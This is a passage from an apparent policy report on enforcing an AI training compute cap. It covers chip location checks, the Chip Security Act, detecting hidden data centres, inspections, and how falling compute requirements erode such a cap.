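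Chips could require a usage licence that the authority renews only after a satisfactory reply to the location test. A hidden chip would stop working when its licence expired, so location checks would restrict smuggled chips as well as produce leads. This would also require a lock that smugglers cannot break, which raises all the difficulties of preventing tampering.

### What CSET found

The most detailed comparison of tracking methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. It covers five kinds of method, one of which has three versions, and assesses whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

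| Method | How it locates a chip | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | The operator's own software lists its equipment | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | The device receives satellite signals | No |
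| Geolocation by network topology | The connections around the chip suggest its location | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

Every method that failed did so on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET is stricter than some earlier work, such as Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which lists video inspections among the measures governments could introduce within about a year. Such inspections may be useful as a stopgap, but the dummy servers described in the Super Micro indictment are a reason to doubt what an owner shows on camera.

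The CSET researchers compared inspections with pings by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Pings also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because a landmark can test another chip at little cost while an inspector has to travel to another site.

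In 2024, IAPS estimated that a ping system would cost under $1 million. CSET called the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which suggests a system robust enough for national use would need more than a few rented servers. Somebody would also have to write the chip software, keep the registry current and investigate the alarms.

CSET supports location verification with some reluctance. It concluded that the method would generate leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but warned of "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

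The recommendations deal mainly with who should run the system. BIS would at first let companies choose any method that met the four criteria, and could require particular methods after a test period. One body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, and for reporting chips that were somewhere else. A separate organisation certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that receive reports, so that a chip company would not be checking on its own customers. Inspectors would visit when the pings produced a lead.

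CSET judged the system by the needs of export enforcement, where the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings and full prevention is impossible. Enforcing a compute cap would require finding a larger share of diverted chips. A system that found 90 per cent of them would be a great success for BIS, but if smugglers diverted 200,000 chips a year, it would still miss 20,000. That many H100s could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

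### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), supporters argued that the United States should not export advanced chips without confidence that the Chinese military would not obtain them.

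Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to let officials verify whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site and ping-based checks. It could also choose a written assurance from the company, which would add little. CSIS notes that the bill introduced in 2025 would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

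Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the word "periodic" because audits on a predictable schedule would give a smuggler time to borrow chips for the inspector's visit or move incriminating equipment away. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point does not depend on legal expertise. Commerce could address this problem by requiring surprise audits in its rules.

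In July 2026 lawmakers moved the Act and two other export-control bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A senior House Republican released the final text on 8 December. It contained three chip measures, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Chip Security Act was one of the three, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll (2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

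#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives take a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview reported on 12 November 2026, that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, by Foster's account, they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

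Nvidia's products are better evidence than Foster's account, which is a supporter's recollection of private talks. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. In late November 2026 La Nación's *Nvidia rastreará la ubicación de sus chips en el extranjero* reported that Nvidia would require foreign operators to track the location of its chips. Nvidia presumably believes that operators can do this.

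However, tracking chips is much easier when the customer cooperates, and the association is right that nobody has tested it at scale on customers who don't. The bill partly allows for this by asking only for techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

Another objection, made by Mark Dalton in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, is that any new security feature gives hackers something else to attack. Dalton also complains that putting the Act into the defence bill has prevented a proper debate. The risk of attack depends on what Commerce requires. Hackers would gain more from attacking software that reports on a data centre's whole inventory than from attacking software that only signs a random number, which is also small enough for outsiders to check thoroughly.

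#### What the Act would do for a compute cap

The CAIS Action Fund rejects the charge that the Act would put a kill switch in every chip. It quotes a clause saying the Act must not be read as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, including kill switches and geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The Act could therefore help a regulator find chips but would not give it authority to require usage licences.

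The Act also applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad. Chips that stay in American data centres would need no mechanism, although a cap would have to cover them too. The Act would not affect smuggled chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install new software.

Foster wants to go further. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to propose in the new year that advanced chips need a licence to operate, and that a check confirm the licence before they connect. Congress would then be debating hardware close to what a compute cap needs. The section on who would control the limits covers the separate dispute over the remote control this would give a government.

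### Location is not use

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip. A company in China can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, upload its data and download the finished model. Because the chips never move, they would pass every location check. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

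Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues against tracking because a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is sound, but location checks also make it harder to smuggle chips physically, so a government would have reason to want both location checks and checks on customers.

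Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to chips. Cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and final users were either unrestricted or licensed, and BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against companies in the United States or abroad. Carnegie argues that it is inconsistent to ban selling a chip to a customer while allowing that customer to rent it. It also favours covering data centres both in the United States and abroad, because a rule for only one would send Chinese customers to the other.

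Remote renting is a larger gap in export controls than it would be in a compute cap. Export controls depend on who is using the chip, which the chip cannot detect. A cap would apply to every user, so a chip in Malaysia that enforced it would limit a customer renting it from Shanghai as well as its owner.

Customer checks would still help enforce a cap where the chips do not. A cloud company has to record how many chips each customer rents and for how long to calculate the bill. Those records give an upper limit on the customer's computation without revealing the data or the model. For example, a customer who rented 10,000 H100s for a month could have done about 10^25 FLOP, while one who rented 100 for a week could have done far less.

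The customer could split the work to stay below a reporting threshold. It might rent 5,000 H100s from one company for a month, save the half-trained model, and continue on 5,000 from another company the next month. Each provider would see only half of the run. The customer could also use two shell companies with one provider, or rent from a reseller. To catch this, providers would have to identify who really owned their customers, require resellers to do the same, and send their totals to a regulator that could add them together.

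These checks work best on large cloud companies, which have compliance departments and a lot to lose. They have no effect on an owner who rents to nobody and has never told a regulator about the data centre.

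## Could a large data centre stay hidden?

Registries, location checks and rental records cover only owners who take part in the system. To enforce a cap on anyone else, regulators have to find their data centres. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, but one with 1,000 would be fairly easy, so whether regulators can find violators depends largely on how many chips it takes to break the cap.

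### Chips already in use

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and had located data centres holding 15 per cent of the total. According to Epoch AI, however, the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, not individual chips, and one newer chip can count as two or more.

The 15 per cent is also out of date. It matches an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* from November 2025, when 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The share had reached 26 per cent by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* put it at 46 per cent on 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. But the world's stock of chips has grown so fast that the amount without a published location has probably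 not fallen.

Most of these chips are not secret. Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest and newest sites, mostly in the United States. A chart it published in June plots more than 50 data centres but only one in China. A government that could demand sales records and electricity bills would find many more.

Most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI did not trace to a particular company could probably also be accounted for. About 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the other owners are mostly smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, along with businesses, research laboratories and government-backed projects. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. These probably include smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

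### Why cooling gives a site away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts. At that scale, operators normally use cooling towers or large chillers to cool the water circulating through the building. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Koopmanschap and Barten found that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers next to a small building is therefore suspicious.

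Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment alongside a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large new buildings and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using its model, it estimated a cooling capacity of 210 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the electrical power supplied to a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time.

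The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that publicly available images are good for following the construction of data centres but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. In Mississippi, for example, the researchers already knew which county to search. The developer of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Inspectors could use images in the same way to check what a country had declared.

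Some large sites also lack the usual visible signs of an AI data centre. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly and give off more heat.

### What each method can find

The table summarises what Koopmanschap and Barten expect at four sizes if the owner makes no special effort to hide.

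| Size in H100-equivalents | Satellite images | Power records | Informants and paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Cooling equipment and power lines normally stand out | As much power as a very large factory | Many staff, permits and sales records |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable | Stands out, but so do factories and cryptocurrency mines | Fewer people and records |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Similar to a hospital or cold store | Few people and records |
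| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to millions of other businesses | Very few people and records |

Power records are most useful for narrowing down a search. A data centre uses a steady amount of electricity day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. There are also between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, according to an estimate that probably misses some in China. An inspector who found a steady 10-megawatt load would still have to visit the site to learn what was using it.

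A government hiding its own data centre could withhold the power records or put the site inside an existing smelter. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors visit every aluminium smelter for this reason. The owner could also generate electricity on site, but generators can be visible. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15. Aircraft produce sharper images than satellites, but the government could refuse them access to its airspace.

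Other kinds of surveillance add little to a wide search. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but only when placed near the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, and note that intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than those in public research.

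#### The 10-megawatt limit

The claim that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts rests on one small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. It detected every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

The sample therefore contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that gap. Four small sites are also too few to show that satellites can never find a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on a single analysis and that a more thorough search might do better.

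False alarms are a problem here, as they are for software that detects training. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would give inspectors a thousand false leads in a search of a million buildings.

The limit applies to power, so more computing fits under it as chips become more efficient. By Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 10 megawatts of newer equipment provides as much computing as about 12,000 H100s.

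### What an undetected site could do

The next table assumes, as before, that each H100 does useful work at 40 per cent of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

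To break a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a violator would need about 80,000 H100s. Breaking a cap of 10^25 would take 800, and breaking a cap of 10^24 would take 80. A site with 80,000 H100s would need roughly 80 megawatts, with cooling equipment and a substation sized to match. A site with 80 would need ten ordinary servers and could fit in a shipping container.

A high cap is therefore much easier to police than a low one. A site with 10,000 H100s could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If satellites reliably found every larger site, no single hidden site could break a cap above that level within a year. To enforce a lower cap, regulators would have to rely mainly on records and informants. This is a problem because better algorithms may force them to lower the cap over time.

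Even a cap of 10^27 is not completely safe. A site with 80,000 H100s falls within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be concealed. A violator could also divide the work among eight sites of 10,000, using the low-communication training methods described earlier, though each extra site would increase the risk of discovery.

The million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents set a rough upper limit on how much compute could be hidden. Working together, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. But a single site holding them all would need about a gigawatt of power and would have been twice as large as the biggest known data centre at the end of 2025. Much more likely, the chips are spread over many places and owners, most of whom have no plan to break a future treaty.

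The Federation of American Scientists says most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Somebody who started building after a cap took effect would have to hide the construction as well as the training run, and find chips that regulators were not tracking. A site that already exists when the cap takes effect is the greater danger.

### Declarations and sales records

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Authorities would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip companies, server makers and distributors. If the records showed that a company had bought 5,000 accelerators but it had declared only 3,000, it would have to present the other 2,000 or show who had bought them.

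Governments could also pay people to come forward. They could buy small clusters, or offer owners cheap electricity for moving their chips to a monitored building. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips so that nobody could repair and secretly use them. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers.

The plan sets a deadline for each size of cluster, starting with the largest because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

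| Deadline | Clusters larger than | Time for that number of H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | 16 | 2 years |

These times are MIRI's, and the assumptions used above would make them about two and a half times as long. Each deadline comes just before the smallest cluster in its group could break the treaty's limit, so larger clusters could break it much sooner. For example, a cluster of 5,000 H100s would not have to be under supervision until day 10, but could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days even on the slower assumptions used above.

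Scher and colleagues partly address this by asking governments to start monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. The plan depends on this preparation, because satellites are unlikely to find a cluster of that size and ten days is very little time to search for it by other means.

Declarations and sales records work best when the government wants to find the chips. If the government is hiding them, it can file a false declaration and order domestic companies to alter their records. Foreign inspectors could compare those records with Nvidia's or TSMC's, but chips made entirely within the country might leave no record abroad.

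### Informants

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers, suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies to get this information, with satellite images as a supplement.

Whistleblower programmes could start soon because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. Informants, like satellites, are therefore less useful against small sites.

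A government could make leaks less likely by choosing loyal staff, telling each of them as little as possible and threatening their families. A whistleblowing programme meant to expose governments would need to let people report abroad and protect those who did. Scher and colleagues also suggest that national leaders call reporting a patriotic or humanitarian duty. That might help in a country whose leaders support the treaty, but leaders running a secret project would tell their staff the opposite.

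Interviews have a similar weakness, because some people can lie without being caught. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's permission, but they may not be able to share their evidence without revealing how they got it. Other governments would then have to decide whether to trust an accusation they could not check.

### Challenge inspections

Tips, power records and satellite images can suggest where to look, but inspectors have to go inside to confirm what is there. They can do this through a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site that the country may or may not have declared. Once inside, they can easily recognise a large data centre by its rows of servers. A container with 100 chips is harder to find on a large site and easier to move before inspectors arrive.

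North Korea's nuclear programme shows the value and limits of inspections. In 1992 the country told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples at the declared plant, and laboratory analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The agency then asked to visit two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

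Inspectors in North Korea had discovered a false declaration because they could enter a declared site, but they could not find out what was at the sites they were forbidden to enter. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop the programme.

Inspectors looking for a secret training run would have less physical evidence than those looking for plutonium production, which leaves traces that can be analysed years later. A developer can copy a finished model onto a few drives, erase the servers and take the drives away. Inspectors who arrived afterwards might find 10,000 undeclared accelerators without being able to prove what the developer had trained on them. To prevent a violation, inspectors would have to arrive before the run ended, within about three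 days for a cap of 10^24 FLOP or a month for 10^25.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was inside a building they could not enter, but they would still have to identify the building.

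## Would a limit on compute still limit what AI can do?

A compute cap limits how many operations a developer may perform. It prevents a dangerous system only while building that system takes more operations than the cap allows, and the number needed for any given ability falls every year.

### Why larger training runs have produced better models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's average error on text it has not seen is its loss. A model with more weights can store more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Both require more compute, so loss has tended to fall as compute has grown. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Lorica (2026) writes in *The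 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as loss has fallen.

The link between computation and ability also depends on the developer's methods and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses this as "effective compute":

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency gain

If this year's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^27 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year ago. A chip that can count operations still cannot measure this gain in efficiency.

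### How fast the requirement falls

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

Other estimates run from threefold to 20-fold a year. The table includes figures from Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher, who wrote the MIRI essay, also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty.

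| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI essay | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI essay | Mostly pretraining, with some later gains | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

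The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. For a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked how the least compute used to reach each score fell over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that such a spread shows the method is unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks. Yet the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year, compared with Scher's 20-fold. Threefold a year now looks like a cautious estimate.

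If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two years a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow capabilities that once required 9 × 10^27 FLOP. With a tenfold fall each year, that figure rises to 10^29 FLOP.

#### Prices fall for other reasons too

The price of using a model has also been falling, partly because chips get cheaper and sellers compete harder. Neither changes how many operations a training run takes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but that better algorithms alone would lower it only about threefold.

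#### Faster gains in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because a larger run also lowers loss. LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, the rate should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes two weaknesses in the data: the sample of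 code was small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

### Where the savings come from

Much of the gain comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is lower than the estimates above, but the runs used at most 10^19 FLOP and left out everything that developers do after pretraining. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

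**Distillation** from a larger "teacher" model can save most of the training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Scher found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. The comparison does not show how much of the saving came from distillation. Published compute totals usually leave out the teacher's training, which Aguirre's accounting rules would include.

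Fine-tuning takes little compute because someone else has already done most of the training. Epoch AI cites a rough 2023 estimate that individual techniques applied after pretraining usually improved a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer could fine-tune it with just under 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. If a new technique were equivalent to even a fivefold increase, the result would match a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the treaty's cap. Nobody has measured whether such a small run could produce that gain in today's models, which already include many of these techniques.

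Reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest recent gains in AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase also finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on pretraining alone would have missed most of this progress. A cap on all training would include reinforcement learning, but companies publish too little about it for outsiders to calculate how much capability each operation adds.

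#### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each problem. Reasoning models do this by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. Ho and Berg (2025), as Epoch AI reports, estimated that early reasoning models reached science and mathematics benchmark scores that would otherwise have required about ten times the training compute.

Some of the compute saved in training is later spent running the model. In Scher's comparison, the smaller Qwen model cost more to run because it wrote far more tokens per answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when developers began using more reinforcement learning, reasoning steps and inference compute, all within a few months. One test, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This suggests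 that the gains depend partly on how much freedom and computation a model has when someone uses it.

A training cap does not restrict this extra work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that this gap may matter less if dangerous results take so much inference that only a large cluster can produce them, since inspectors would already be monitoring such clusters. Aguirre's separate speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would also help, but better methods weaken that limit too. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. At those rates, 10^20 FLOP/s would support about 1.8 times as much agent work after a year.

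### Delaying the frontier or keeping an ability scarce

A government might cap compute to delay the most capable AI systems, or to prevent most people from getting access to a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A cap can delay those systems and still fail to prevent that access.

Suppose an ability would need 10^29 FLOP with today's methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year and the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year from 10^27 FLOP, developers would reach the ability in about 1.8 years. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to wait about 4.2 years for a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a delay of nearly two and a half years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the cap would delay them by less than ten months.

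Over the same 4.2 years, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fall to 10^25. About 800 H100s could perform that many operations in a year, so an ability that only the richest companies can afford now would be within reach of many others. At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, the same drop would take about a year and a half.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives reasons why followers may advance faster than leaders. Followers know that the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model to generate training data. This last method, called distillation, spreads an ability without making a more capable model possible, because the leader's model has to exist first.

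If a cap were imposed before anyone had built a model with a dangerous ability, later developers would have no such model to help train their own and no proof that the ability was achievable. Estimates based on years of open competition may therefore overstate how quickly the compute needed for a forbidden ability would fall. A cap would come too late to remove either advantage for abilities that downloadable models already have.

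### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

The calculation above assumes that efficiency improves equally fast with or without a cap, but some methods improve efficiency more in larger runs. In one experiment, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains it measured from 2017 to 2023. Most of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have come from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap would stop runs from growing.

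That result depends on extrapolating from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one that used only slightly less compute. In his invented example, a measured gain of about 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold if training compute stays fixed. If those were annual rates, a hundredfold gain would take about five years instead of 3.8.

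A cap could also push companies to search harder for better training methods. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses the drawbacks of a limit based on pretraining. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, such a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the delay to find better ways to train. Under a training cap, they could use the chips freed from giant runs for thousands of smaller experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of research without a shortage of compute holding it back, though a shortage could still appear later.

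A cap would therefore probably slow progress in efficiency somewhat, but there is little reason to expect it to stop.

### Is compute a fair measure of risk?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that fixed compute limits are a poor guide to risk. One reason, given in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that compute is an imperfect measure of ability, and ability is an imperfect measure of the harm a model might do, so compute is an even less reliable measure of harm. The paper recommends against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a cap uses it.

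Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. Regulators can measure it early in a model's life, outsiders can check the figure, and it correlates with both ability and risk. But they say regulators should not use compute alone to decide what precautions a model needs. Their argument supports a threshold that triggers an examination much more than it supports an outright ban.

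Supporters of a cap can reply that examining a model may come too late. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, other governments could not verify that every copy had been deleted. A developer knows the planned compute before the model exists, so compute is useful for a precautionary limit despite its faults. This argument is strongest for training runs far larger than any before, and it does not show that a model just below the cap is safe.

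Regulators also have reasons both to raise and to lower a fixed compute threshold. Frontier training runs keep growing, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. But better methods let developers do more with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator who looked only at the growing number of models above the threshold might raise it while smaller runs were becoming more dangerous.

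Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure instead. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation. But as Kaplan points out, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, and figures from different companies are hard to compare. A loss limit is also poorly suited to hardware enforcement, because a chip can stop after a set number of operations, but someone has to test a model on agreed text to find its loss.

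### Lowering the cap

Aguirre proposes letting the international agency lower the cap over time to offset better methods. The next table shows how far a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to keep the same abilities out of reach, and how many H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could exceed the lowered cap in a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after two years | H100s needed | Cap after four years | H100s needed |
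|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8,800 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 980 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 790 | 10^23 | 8 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 | 6 × 10^21 | Less than 1 |

After four years at the slowest rate, inspectors would be looking for clusters of about 1,000 chips, which satellites cannot reliably detect. At the faster rates, the cap would fall below MIRI's limit within three years. Each reduction would also prohibit training runs that had been legal the year before, including harmless ones, and bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

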